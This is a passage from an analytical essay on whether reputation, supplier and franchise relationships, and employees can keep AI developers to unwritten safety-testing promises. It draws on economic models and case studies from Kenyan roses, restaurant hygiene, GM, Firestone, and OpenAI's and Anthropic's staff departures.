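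The accident rates above show why. Suppose customers are 99% sure that a developer is committed to careful testing, and think that otherwise it would be careless. A careless developer is six times as likely to have an accident, so one accident lowers the odds that the developer is committed from 99:1 to 16.5:1, which leaves customers 94% sure. A second accident would reduce this to 73% and a third to 31%. A careless developer has an accident about once in 17 years, so three would take 50 years on average, and customers would regain some confidence in the years without accidents.

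The developer can therefore neglect safety now and then with almost no damage to its reputation. But if it does so repeatedly, the accidents add up, and customers eventually learn that it was never committed to safety. Cripps and colleagues proved that this happens almost surely in every equilibrium, however patient the firm is. If customers could see every lapse, the reputation could last forever, because the developer would know that a single lapse would end it and would have a reason to avoid one.

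The proof concerns the very long run and gives no date by which a reputation must fade. The extra trust that comes from uncertainty about a developer's character eventually disappears, but the proof doesn't rule out promises that rest on incentives alone.

Such a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' doubt about the firm. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture *Reputation in Markets*, describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept and occasionally switches between the two without customers seeing. If effort is cheap enough, a competent firm may work hard indefinitely, because it must keep showing that it has not become inept. If the firm never changes, customers eventually become so sure of it that it can safely slack off. Customers foresee this, and in equilibria where effort depends only on reputation, the firm makes no effort even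 at the start. It also makes none if its type is redrawn every period, because customers then can't predict its future from its record. By this reasoning, occasional changes of leadership could help keep an AI developer careful, but constant turnover would make its record useless.

### Customers who pay to check

Customers can inspect a developer's work rather than only wait for accidents, although this takes time and money. In the base case, they would not need to inspect every year. If one thorough inspection could show whether the developer had neglected safety, and customers inspected one year in four, chosen at random, a year's neglect would cost the developer an average of 0.25 × 90 = 22.5, just enough to deter it.

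Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, modelled how often users would actually choose to check. They define trust as checking less often. Developers in the model build either safe or unsafe systems, and users follow one of five strategies:

| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Always adopt | Uses the system every time and never checks |
| Never adopt | Stays away |
| Tit for tat | Starts by using the system, checks every time, and continues only if the developer was safe last time |
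| Trust after good conduct | Plays tit for tat until the developer has been safe several times running, then uses the system and checks only occasionally |
| Distrust after bad conduct | Plays tit for tat until the developer has been unsafe several times running, then stays away and checks only occasionally |

In the main simulations, each pair of user and developer meets ten times. Each time, a safe system is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one is worth −0.8, and the developer earns 4 whenever someone uses its system. Safety costs the developer 0.5. Users who come to trust or distrust a developer do so after three consistent results, and then check a quarter of the time. Users and developers who do badly tend to copy those who do better.

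Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can last. In the first, users stay away and developers build unsafe systems, which is stable if unsafe systems harm their users. In the second, everyone adopts unsafe systems, which is stable if those systems are still of some use and the penalty for building them is smaller than the cost of safety. In the third, everyone adopts safe systems without checking, which is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

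Low-cost checking can keep developers safe even when the penalty alone is too small to do so. In one set of simulations with very large populations, the penalty was 0.1, a fifth of the cost of safety. When checks cost little, developers soon all became safe, and most users followed the strategy that switches to distrust after bad conduct. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. Users stopped checking once developers were safe, developers took advantage, and users began to check again. When a check cost 1, a quarter of what a safe system is worth to the user, most users at first adopted systems without checking. Developers then became unsafe, and users left.

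Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn from their own trial and error. Safety survived at higher checking costs in these simulations, because a few users kept checking. With the standard settings, it collapsed at a checking cost of 2. When the learners experimented ten times as often, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost.

The lesson that some users must keep checking seems sound, but checking is much easier in the model than it is for AI safety. In the model, a check always reveals whether the developer was safe, and Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out incidents that only some people can see. Most customers of an AI developer cannot buy such a check. The model also penalizes every unsafe developer whose system someone uses, whether or not anyone checked. If the authorities caught only one unsafe developer in 20, the fine would have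 to be 20 times as large to have the same effect.

Trust may make neglect less likely to be discovered. *Not Quite Shipshape* (2026), a study of company performance, notes that a good reputation can shield a firm from scrutiny. In the base case, a developer would keep its promise if its customers caught neglect 30% of the time. If its good record led them to relax and catch neglect only 15% of the time, the average cost of neglect would fall to 13.5, and the developer would start to cheat.

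### Disasters too rare to learn from

Reputation works worst for the most serious accidents. Suppose careful testing prevents a disaster that would otherwise have a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A developer with a stake of 90 loses an average of 0.001 × 90 = 0.09 from a year of neglect but saves 20. To deter neglect, its stake would have to be 20,000, more than 200 times as large.

Customers cannot tell whether the developer is careful. A careless one has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. If customers began by thinking it equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a disaster would raise their confidence that it is careful from 50% to only about 50.25%. The first clear sign of neglect may be the disaster itself. In Green and Porter's cartel, the signal was a low price, which cost the firms some profit but did no lasting damage. Here,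 by the time customers have a reason to leave, the people they might have protected by leaving have already been harmed.

Harsher punishment cannot close the gap, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose the disaster would do 1,000,000 in damage, mostly to third parties. A year of neglect saves the developer 20 but raises the chance of disaster by 0.001, causing 1,000 in expected harm. Even if a court could seize 200 in assets on top of the 90 the developer loses in reputation, its own expected loss would be 0.001 × 290 = 0.29. Doubling the damage would not change this figure.

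Reputation gives a developer in financial trouble even less reason to invest in safety. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn consider a firm that must close if its reputation falls below some level. When customers learn gradually from noisy information, the firm stops investing as it approaches that level, because it expects to close too soon to benefit. So reputation may do the least to restrain the developers most tempted to save money on safety.

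Smaller failures could provide an earlier warning. Suppose leaks of customer data happen to 2% of careful developers each year and 40% of careless ones, and customers leave after any leak. By the same calculation as before, a developer would then stay careful even if carelessness saved it up to 29, which is more than the 20 it could actually save. But this protects against disasters only if the work that prevents leaks also prevents disasters. Otherwise, a developer that can stop the leaks cheaply can keep its customers while neglecting the tests that would prevent a disaster.

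## What do supplier and franchise relationships show?

The models so far predict that a firm keeps an unwritten promise only while its future business is worth more than what it would gain by cheating. Researchers can rarely test this directly because they usually can't observe either amount. The Kenyan rose trade is an exception because weekly prices on a public market show how much a firm could gain by cheating.

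### What a rose grower could gain by cheating

Kenyan growers can sell roses through the Dutch auctions, which check the quality and make sure the buyer pays, or ship them directly to a foreign wholesaler who expects regular deliveries at a steady price. Courts are of little help with direct sales. Roses wilt quickly, so a wholesaler can refuse to pay by claiming that they arrived in poor condition, and the grower can always claim the opposite. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, surveyed 74 growers and found that only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer. Fewer than a third of those contracts included any terms on volumes, quality or delivery dates.

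Suppose a grower has promised a wholesaler 1,000 roses at €0.12 each, in a week when the auctions pay €0.20. The grower would gain €80 by sending the roses to the auctions instead. If the grower delivers them, the wholesaler could save €120 by refusing to pay. When both keep their word, the future of the relationship must be worth at least €80 to the grower and €120 to the wholesaler. These minimums add up to €200, which is what the roses would have sold for at auction. The sum does not depend on the agreed price, just as it did not depend on the bonus in MacLeod and Malcomson's model.

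Macchiavello and Morjaria used customs records to make this calculation for each relationship's most tempting week of the season, often the week of Valentine's Day. In the 2006–07 season, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its average weekly sales, or about 7% of a year's trade.

This is a minimum, but it may be close to the true value. If two partners already trade as much as they can trust each other with, a higher auction price should make them trade less, so that the total temptation stays the same. When the auction price was 10% higher than usual for the time of year, the quantity traded was about 9% lower. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from 2% to 17%, but it suggests that growers and wholesalers kept their promises small enough to be worth keeping. (In the coffee trade, some sellers have broken contracts after a sudden jump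 in the market price.)

Older relationships were worth more. Within the same relationship, the value rose by about half each time the number of past shipments doubled. Levin's model cannot explain this because its best terms stay the same from year to year. Macchiavello and Morjaria think buyers gradually learned which growers they could rely on. But the partners may instead have become better at working together, and the records from ordinary seasons cannot rule this out.

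### Which buyers got their roses in a crisis

After a disputed presidential election in December 2007, ethnic violence broke out in some of Kenya's rose-growing regions but not in others. None of the 74 growers had expected it. Those in the affected regions lost half their workers on average and could replace very few. They could still try to deliver by paying overtime, hiring guards or setting up camps where threatened workers could stay. Buyers abroad knew whether the roses had arrived but could not easily see how hard a grower had tried to deliver them.

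Growers protected their regular buyers. In the affected regions, direct deliveries fell by about 17% and sales to the auctions by about half, even though the auctions were paying more than most direct buyers. Macchiavello and Morjaria also estimate that growers who sold only at auction lost 40 percentage points more of their workforce than those who sold only to direct buyers, after adjusting for location and the make-up of the workforce. That comparison covers only 42 firms, and without most of the adjustments the difference is 17 points and could be due to chance.

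Macchiavello and Morjaria compared buyers supplied by the same grower and found that deliveries held up best when the buyer and grower had already completed about 500 shipments. Buyers with shorter or longer histories fared worse, and they estimate that a buyer with 1,000 past shipments fared no better than a new one. In the peaceful regions, the age of the relationship made no difference.

They argue that a grower has little to lose in a new relationship. A few years later the relationship is valuable, but the buyer still has some doubts, so a missed delivery could end it. After many hundreds of deliveries, the buyer is sure that the grower is reliable and will blame the violence for a missed delivery. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn similarly predicted that a firm with an excellent reputation may have little reason to protect it. The evidence for the later part of this pattern is thin, because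 only about a quarter of the relationships in the violent regions had passed 500 shipments.

A long-standing buyer who forgives a grower in such a crisis is probably right. Forgiving an AI developer would be riskier, because customers who are sure that a developer is careful may excuse an incident that better testing would have prevented.

### Next year's roadworks

If firms keep promises to protect future business, they should keep them less reliably when they expect little of it. This is hard to test in most industries, because partners who work well together also give each other more work. A link between good work and future orders could therefore mean that the expectation of orders encouraged good work, or that good work brought in the orders.

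Gil and Marion (2009), in *The Role of Repeated Interactions, Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational [Sub]Contracting*, avoided this problem by studying Californian road building. The state awards each job to the lowest bidder, and every bidder must name its main subcontractors in advance. Replacing a subcontractor is expensive once work has begun, so a subcontractor can work slowly or hold out for more money. Contractors bid higher when they fear this. The amount of upcoming work depends mainly on which roads need building or repair, and hardly at all on how well a particular contractor and subcontractor get on.

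The study covers 5,120 auctions between 1996 and 2005, with 26,125 bids from 1,735 contractors. Contractors who had worked more often with the relevant subcontractors bid lower and were more likely to bid at all. But past dealings had no detectable effect if the state had no contracts up for bid in the area over the following year. The more work was coming, the more past dealings lowered bids. Work more than a year away made no difference, perhaps because firms knew less about it or cared less about distant profits.

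This is good evidence that familiarity alone did not lower the bids. If contractors had only learned to coordinate with their subcontractors, that would have helped just as much in a quiet year. It is less clear what the subcontractors did differently, because Gil and Marion observed bids and not the quality of the work. Areas with a lot of roadwork may also differ in other ways, such as how many firms compete there.

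A long history with a customer is therefore weak assurance, by itself, that an AI developer will keep testing carefully. The history gives the developer little reason to do so if the customer is about to switch to another supplier or the developer expects to leave that market.

### Why General Motors could not copy Toyota

A company may know that trust is valuable and still find it hard to build. General Motors had more money than Toyota in the early 1980s and could study Toyota's methods at a factory the two ran together in California. GM still took more than 20 years to adopt them consistently. Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, argue that the methods depended on unwritten promises that GM's suppliers and workers did not believe.

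Parts from outside suppliers made up 70% of GM's costs. GM typically gave suppliers one-year contracts, wrote precise specifications, kept six to eight suppliers for each part and chose mainly on price. The average part's design changed at least once, and the supplier could then charge heavily for altering the contract. Toyota specified a part's outer dimensions and function and let the supplier design the rest. If the part needed changes, the supplier made them and the two companies settled the cost afterwards.

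Toyota pushed its suppliers hard to cut costs and defects, gave less business to those who fell short and dropped those who did not improve. It also collected more data on its suppliers than GM did, but it used the data to find the causes of problems and did not tie large rewards to any single measure. This is close to the best approach in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when much of the work is hard to measure.

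Helper and Henderson cite a study of American suppliers that sold both to Toyota and to American carmakers. Between 1990 and 1996, the average supplier halved its defects for Toyota but cut them by only 26% for its largest American customer. Since the suppliers were the same, the gap must have something to do with the customer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of trust, though, because Toyota's engineers also worked closely with suppliers to solve problems.

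GM's past made its new promises to suppliers hard to believe. In 1982 its head of purchasing called for "mutual trust and confidence" with suppliers, but one purchasing agent admitted that they still thought good purchasing meant having many vendors fight over a job. In 1984 GM wanted suppliers to move next to its Buick plant, but gave them no assurance of future business to justify the expense.

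GM did make some progress. In a 1989 survey, suppliers trusted it more than the other two big Detroit carmakers to help them rather than switch at once to a cheaper rival. GM then lost nearly $5 billion in North America in 1991. Its board replaced the chief executive, and the new purchasing chief made suppliers bid again for all their contracts. By 1993, suppliers again felt they could not trust GM. The company had given up trust it spent years building, as the theory would predict when a firm suddenly needs cash more than future goodwill.

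Some managers also misunderstood what they were supposed to copy. One GM vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of the joint factory and make another plant look the same. An AI developer could similarly copy a rival's published safety framework without adopting the habits that make people follow up a strange test result.

This is only one company's history, and GM's decline had other causes. Helper and Henderson also blame years of denial for the fall in GM's share of the American market from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, when it went bankrupt. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of GM's trouble with suppliers and workers came from disbelief and how much from misunderstanding. But the joint factory, where most of the workers were former GM employees, nearly matched the quality of Toyota's Japanese plants, which makes it hard to attribute the difference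 between the companies to American workers or Japanese culture.

### Franchises and the threat of termination

A supplier mostly risks its own reputation, while a franchisee risks one it shares with the rest of the chain. The franchisee pays to run an outlet under the chain's name and keeps the remaining profit, so it has a reason to work hard but less reason to protect the name. A traveller who has a bad meal at a motorway outlet may avoid the whole chain, but would probably never have returned to that outlet anyway.

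Benjamin Klein, who wrote the paper on quality premiums with Leffler, argued in 1980 that some franchise terms that look unfair help to solve this problem. Many contracts let the chain end the franchise at short notice, and some make the owner rent the premises from the chain. An owner who loses the franchise also loses any money spent on the outlet that they cannot recover, and this potential loss works as collateral. A chain could abuse its power by throwing out good owners and taking over their outlets, but new applicants would then hear about it and pay less to join.

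Companies outside franchising also use this kind of control. Klein (1995), in *The Economics of Franchise Contracts*, points out that a perfume maker may hire and train its own staff to work in a department store, and that Ralph Lauren may build its own section of a store at its own expense. Both companies are protecting a brand that the store's employees could damage.

The threat of termination works only if owners have something to lose. *Costs of Control* (Kaufmann and Lafontaine, 1994) used financial data to estimate how much profit McDonald's left to its franchisees. After subtracting the cost of entry, a new owner could expect future profits above a normal return, worth about $300,000 to $455,000 in 1982 dollars. Owners who had already paid to set up their restaurants had more to lose. McDonald's could in principle have charged new owners the whole amount upfront without weakening the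 threat, since they would still have lost the later profits if it ended the franchise. Kaufmann and Lafontaine argue that it did not do so because the people it wanted as owners could not afford to pay.

Here too, the chance of discovery matters as much as the stake. If skimping on cleanliness carried a 5% chance each year of losing the franchise, an owner with $300,000 at stake would have a financial reason to skimp whenever it saved more than $15,000 a year. A chain can raise the chance of discovery by sending inspectors, which most customers of an AI developer cannot do. Kaufmann and Lafontaine's estimate shows that owners had profits to lose, but it does not show that the fear of losing them kept kitchens clean.

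### Kitchens that customers could not see

Restaurant hygiene is the closest match to hidden safety effort in AI. Diners cannot see the kitchen, and a careless kitchen usually makes nobody ill. Someone who does fall ill may not know which meal caused it. Like testing an AI model, good hygiene costs money every day, and its main benefit is that harm doesn't occur.

Outside researchers usually cannot see hidden effort either, but health inspectors in Los Angeles County had been scoring it in restaurants. They took off points for each fault, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. Until 1998 customers could ask for a restaurant's report but almost never did. Inspectors could not fine anyone, and apart from emergencies they closed a restaurant only if it scored below 60 out of 100 twice in a row. So a restaurant that was much cleaner than it had to be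 probably had some reason other than its inspection score.

Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, examined 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants between July 1995 and December 1998. They compared chains with independent restaurants, because a customer can judge one branch of a chain by experience at another. They also compared company-owned and franchised outlets of the same chain, which customers could not tell apart.

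The base case shows why ownership should matter. Suppose each outlet has 90 at stake in its reputation and would save 20 a year by neglecting hygiene. Each year, neglect in one kitchen has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that destroys trust in the whole brand.

- An independent restaurant loses 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 on average by neglecting hygiene, so it takes the saving of 20.
- The owner of one franchised outlet in a chain of 100 faces the same figures and does the same, unless the chain catches them.
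- A company that owns all 100 outlets has 9,000 to lose, so neglect in just one kitchen costs it 180 on average. Neglecting all of them would save 2,000, but the chance of at least one scandal would be 87% and the average loss about 7,800.

Before customers could see the scores, chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than independent ones in the same city that were similar in size, type of food and other characteristics. Franchised outlets scored 0.6 points lower than chain-owned ones. Chains with more branches in Los Angeles also scored higher, as expected if customers judge one branch by their experience at another.

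Chains may have cleaner kitchens because cleaning costs them less, so Jin and Leslie used a rule change to isolate the effect of reputation. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began giving restaurants a card with a grade of A, B or C to display in the window. Customers no longer had to rely on a chain's name to judge a branch's hygiene. If reputation had been keeping chains cleaner, their advantage should have shrunk, and franchised outlets should have caught up with company-owned ones.

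Both things happened. The average score for all restaurants rose from 77 to 90, but chains improved by 3.9 points less than independent restaurants, and franchised outlets by 1.1 points more than company-owned ones. The raw averages for the six largest chains vary a good deal:

| Chain | Lead of company-owned outlets before grade cards (points) | Lead afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| El Pollo Loco | 4.9 | 1.0 |
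| Burger King | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| KFC | 3.4 | −1.2 |
| Jack in the Box | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Taco Bell | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| McDonald's | −0.7 | −1.2 |

At Burger King, franchised outlets were clearly less clean than company-owned ones when only the shared name was at stake, and they caught up once each branch had its own grade. At McDonald's, franchised outlets were slightly cleaner from the start. This fits Kaufmann and Lafontaine's finding that McDonald's franchisees had a lot to lose. However, Taco Bell had no gap either, and six chains are too few to settle whether that explains the difference.

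The evidence on franchises is stronger than the evidence on chains as a whole. After 1998, scores bunched near the top of the scale, and their overall spread roughly halved. The average gap between chains and independent restaurants also roughly halved, so at least part of that change may only reflect the bunching. Bunching alone would shrink the gap between Burger King's two kinds of outlet but probably would not close it completely.

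Some of Jin and Leslie's other results are mixed. Among restaurants in the same city with similar scores after the change, the earlier difference between franchised and company-owned outlets was too small to distinguish from chance. Hygiene also improved at the 20 outlets that passed from a chain to a franchisee before the grade cards, although it should have got worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of any kind tend to make improvements at first.

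Jin and Leslie also asked whether independent restaurants were cleaner where more of their customers came back. Direct measures gave contradictory results. Restaurants in areas with more hotel workers, and so presumably more tourists, were cleaner, although fewer returning customers should have made them dirtier. However, the grade cards changed the ranking of neighbourhoods by restaurant cleanliness, which had hardly moved the year before. They take this to mean that, before the cards, customers in some areas knew more about their local restaurants than customers in others.

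Jin and Leslie calculate that reputation improved hygiene at chain restaurants by about 70% as much as grade cards later did at independent ones. But only 11% of restaurants belonged to chains, and about three quarters of all restaurants fell short of an A before the cards were introduced. Leslie and Jin (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene once the cards were up. Apparently, most restaurants could have been cleaner before then, but had too little to gain from it while customers couldn't see the difference.

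### From kitchens to AI developers

An AI developer that serves the same model to millions of people is like a company that owns every outlet in a large chain. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million could surface within days, and the developer's whole business would suffer. Reputation should therefore give a developer a strong reason to fix common faults, as it gave chains a reason to keep their kitchens clean. That reason is weaker for faults that matter only in very rare circumstances, because even millions of ordinary conversations may never reveal them.

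Developers also share a reputation, though more loosely than franchisees do. If one of them causes a serious accident, the public may lose confidence in AI companies generally, and careful developers would bear part of the damage. Each developer is therefore somewhat like a franchisee, who keeps all the money saved by neglecting standards but bears only some of the loss. However, no company owns the AI industry's reputation. McDonald's can inspect a restaurant, end the franchise and find another owner, but no AI developer can do this to its rivals.

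The same conflict can arise inside a single developer. A product team whose bonuses depend on launching on time gains from cutting tests short, while the whole company bears the risk to its reputation. Here, a headquarters can send its own people to check the work. Whether it does depends on how much the company itself stands to lose.

The evidence from the rose trade and roadworks applies well to promises whose results can soon be seen, such as keeping a service running or fixing a reported fault by an agreed date. A wholesaler knows within days whether the roses have arrived, and a contractor can see whether the drains are in. Diners in Los Angeles eventually got grades in restaurant windows, based on a list of faults that inspectors already knew how to find. But a company that buys access to an AI model may use it for years and then replace it with a newer one without ever learning how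 well the developer tested it.

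## Can employees hold a developer to its promises?

Unlike customers, the staff who test a developer's models can tell when it neglects safety work. If they leave over it, the developer loses their labour, and if they also say why, customers may learn of the neglect.

The base case gives a rough idea of the effect's possible size. If customers discover a year of neglect only 5% of the time, the developer loses 4.5 on average and saves 20, so it cheats. If staff always notice, their leaving would have to cost the developer another 15.5 to deter it. At 0.5 per researcher, 31 would have to leave. Far fewer people could be enough if they told outsiders, because neglect stops being profitable once the chance of discovery reaches 22%, and one well-placed researcher who speaks publicly might raise it that far.

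### A bonus the employer could refuse to pay

Lincoln Electric, an Ohio maker of welding equipment, is a famous example of an employer keeping an unwritten promise to its staff. When the company cut hours and pay in the Depression, its workers offered to work longer in exchange for a share of the profits. The first bonus, in 1934, averaged 30% of regular pay, according to the company history *Lincoln Electric Co*, and the bonus has always been discretionary. Lincoln also measures individual output, but a bonus that depends partly on managers' judgement can reward work that is harder to measure.

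The promise became expensive to keep in the early 1990s, when Lincoln was losing money abroad. Its chief executive, Donald Hastings, borrowed about $52 million to pay the bonus, as Kellogg Insight's *Managing Trust in the Workplace* recounts. Hastings also taught the staff to read the company's finances, so they could see that it wasn't hiding money from them, and asked them to raise American production from 75–80% of capacity to 100%. Experienced workers gave up holidays to train new ones, and sales rose sharply. HeraldNet's *Year-end bonus checks become fewer, smaller* later reported that the bonus, paid for the 70th consecutive year, averaged $10,800.

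As with the Kenyan roses, the loan suggests a minimum value for the relationship. Hastings acted as if the workers' future goodwill was worth more to Lincoln than $52 million. But the workers also owned an estimated 30% of the company in the early 1990s, so they had other reasons to help it recover.

Lincoln's workers could tell at once whether the company had paid them, and each of them would have lost money if it hadn't. A developer's promise to test its AI models carefully mainly benefits people other than its staff. When a developer and its staff both value their relationship, they can use it to enforce whatever they want from each other. If staff care about safety, that may include careful testing, but the two sides could also use the relationship to support an understanding that everyone will launch early, keep quiet and share the profits.

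### Seven firms and ten workers

One company's history can't show whether a lasting relationship causes good work or merely accompanies it. Brown, Falk and Fehr's *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004) tested this in a laboratory, where students in Zurich played seven firms and ten workers for 15 periods. Each firm could hire one worker per period, so at least three workers went without a job and earned 5 each. A firm offered a wage, w, and asked for a certain effort. The worker who accepted then chose the actual effort, e, from 1 to 10. The firm earned 10e − w, and the worker earned w minus the cost of the effort, which rose from 0 at the lowest effort to 18 at the highest. An effort of 7 cost the worker 10 and brought the firm 60 more than the minimum effort did.

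The experimenters ran three versions. In one, nobody enforced the requested effort, but everyone kept the same identity number, so a firm could make a private offer to a worker who had served it well. In another they reshuffled the numbers every period, which made lasting relationships impossible. In the third they enforced the requested effort. A follow-up, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, gives the averages:

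| Version | Effort | Wage | Firm's profit | Worker's earnings | Trades in pairs lasting six periods or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement, fixed identities | 6.9 | 40 | 29 | 29 | 45% |
| No enforcement, reshuffled identities | 3.3 | 24 | 9 | 21 | None possible |
| Enforced effort | 9.3 | 33 | 60 | 17 | 4% |

Workers' effort doubled when they could form lasting relationships with firms. Hardly any formed them when the experimenters enforced effort. Firms punished poor work by ending the relationship and shared the gains generously with workers in lasting ones. Effort fell sharply in the last few periods, which fits Klein and Leffler's argument about known end dates.

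Good AI researchers are scarce, however, and the 2011 experiment also tested a shortage of workers, with ten firms and seven workers. Workers accepted only 72% of the offers to stay with their firm, compared with 98% when jobs were scarce. The share of trades in long-term pairs fell to 23%, but it varied so much between sessions that the fall could be due to chance. Average effort hardly changed, at 6.7. Brown and colleagues think this was because competition raised the average wage to 54, and fair-minded workers responded to higher wages with more effort.

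In 16 cases, a worker turned down their current firm and took a lower wage elsewhere. In 14 of these, the current firm had cut its offer or failed to raise it. Some people seem willing to give up money to leave an employer who disappoints them. Staff would have to do roughly the same to hold an AI developer to its promises, but these workers were disappointed about their own pay, and the stakes were small.

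### Defective tyres from Decatur

At the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone, hidden safety work went wrong when the employment relationship broke down. In early 1994 the company demanded that its union accept 12-hour shifts rotating between day and night, 30% lower pay for new workers and other concessions. The union's contract ran out in April, and in July 4,200 workers went on strike, including those at a large plant in Decatur, Illinois. The company began hiring replacements almost immediately. The union offered to return unconditionally in May 1995, but the company kept the replacements and took strikers back only as it needed them. The two sides did not settle until December 1996.

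Workers still made tyres largely by hand, and at Decatur they had a lot of discretion over details like how carefully they wrapped the steel belts. A badly made tyre could run for years before its tread came off. By 2000, customers had returned, because of this fault, about one in 400 of the tyres made at Decatur in 1995. Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres that August, and American regulators linked the tyres under investigation to 271 deaths.

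The recall and lawsuits made the company's confidential records public. Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, used them to compare tyres by plant and date. Four years after production, tyres made at Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim for damage or injury as tyres from other plants. They estimate that claims were 339% higher for tyres made there during the dispute, after adjusting for tyre age and type, the number produced and the plant's usual record. They attribute more than 40 deaths to the extra defects.

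The dates do not fit the obvious explanation that inexperienced replacement workers caused the defects. Complaints were high for tyres made in early 1994, before the strike, when the regular workers faced the company's demands. They were relatively low for tyres made in the following months, as replacements took over much of the work. The highest peak came in late 1995 and early 1996, when replacements and returning strikers were working side by side. Krueger and Mas suspect that friction between these groups and with their supervisors caused many of the defects. The defects began to decline after the settlement, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products* (2003).

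In Firestone's own engineering tests, tyres made at Decatur during the dispute also did worse than others at the same speed, load and temperature, so neither hot weather nor the design of Ford's cars can explain the whole pattern. Krueger and Mas still call their evidence circumstantial. Researchers could study this dispute only because of records left by the scandal that followed, and strikes that did not harm quality would have left no such records.

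The company lost far more than it could have saved on wages. If all 4,200 strikers had taken the cut of $5.34 an hour that some of them faced, the company would have saved about $45 million a year. In the four months after the recall, its market value fell by $9.2 billion. Not all of that was due to the dispute, but fear of a loss on this scale should have been enough to deter the company. It probably did not see a dispute over pay and shifts as a risk to safety, and reputation can deter neglect only when managers recognise it.

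An AI developer depends on its testers' goodwill in much the same way, since a careless tester's report can look just like a careful one's. But staff can hardly discipline their employer by working carelessly, because that would harm strangers, as it harmed people driving on Firestone tires.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually measurable safety promise. It said that over four years it would give a new team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

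The promise was not entirely clear. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, it owed the team 20. If its capacity then doubled every year, those 20 units would be only 1.25% of the total after the four years. OpenAI also did not say how quickly the team would get its share, so if the team received little in the first year, outsiders could not have known whether OpenAI was breaking its promise.

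The team could tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because it had to ask for the processors. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." A few days later, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the 20%. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

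The staff acted as the theory requires. They noticed the shortfall, two of the most senior people left, and the public heard about it. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, before the end of the month. Yet the threat of such departures had not made OpenAI give the team the computing power it had promised, and once the two had left, the team no longer existed.

### Shares, silence and the pull of the leading laboratory

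The public might easily have heard less. Also in May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, declined to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Such an agreement keeps the cost of a resignation down to the lost labour, since customers never learn why the person left. In the base case, 31 researchers would again have to go. (Laws that protect whistleblowers can override some of these agreements.)

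Shares can keep people in their jobs even without an agreement of this kind. AI developers pay staff partly in shares that employees earn, or "vest", over several years. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in unvested shares by leaving. A rival laboratory may match that sum to hire the researcher, but a university or a regulator will not. If the developer grants new shares every year, leaving always means giving up some that have not vested. Vested shares give employees less reason to stay once they can sell them freely, which a public share offering like Anthropic's eventually allows.

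Owning shares also gives staff the same reason to neglect safety that the other owners have. If staff own a tenth of the developer in the base case, they receive 2 of the 20 that a year's neglect saves. At a 5% chance of discovery, their share of the expected loss in reputation is only 0.45. Staff who oppose neglect must do so because they care about something other than their shares, such as their professional standards or the people neglect could harm.

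Many researchers also want to work on the most capable models, which only a few companies have. Those who care most about safety may stay because they expect to do more good inside the company than outside it. If they do leave, their less worried colleagues remain and will put up less resistance to the next broken promise.

### Resignations and warnings in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million people. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon's shares would have begun to vest two months later. The warning is more believable because Coxon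 lost money by giving it. But Coxon had joined Anthropic only that year, and a colleague with several years of shares would have had more to lose.

Coxon's complaint was mainly about the race between developers. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. A customer would have learned little from this about whether Anthropic had skipped a promised test.

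Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger was referring to future systems far more capable than people, and said that the risk from current models was low. Hubinger stayed at the company, although Coxon, who broadly agreed about the danger, quit. Both spoke openly, so Anthropic's staff evidently have some freedom to criticise the company.

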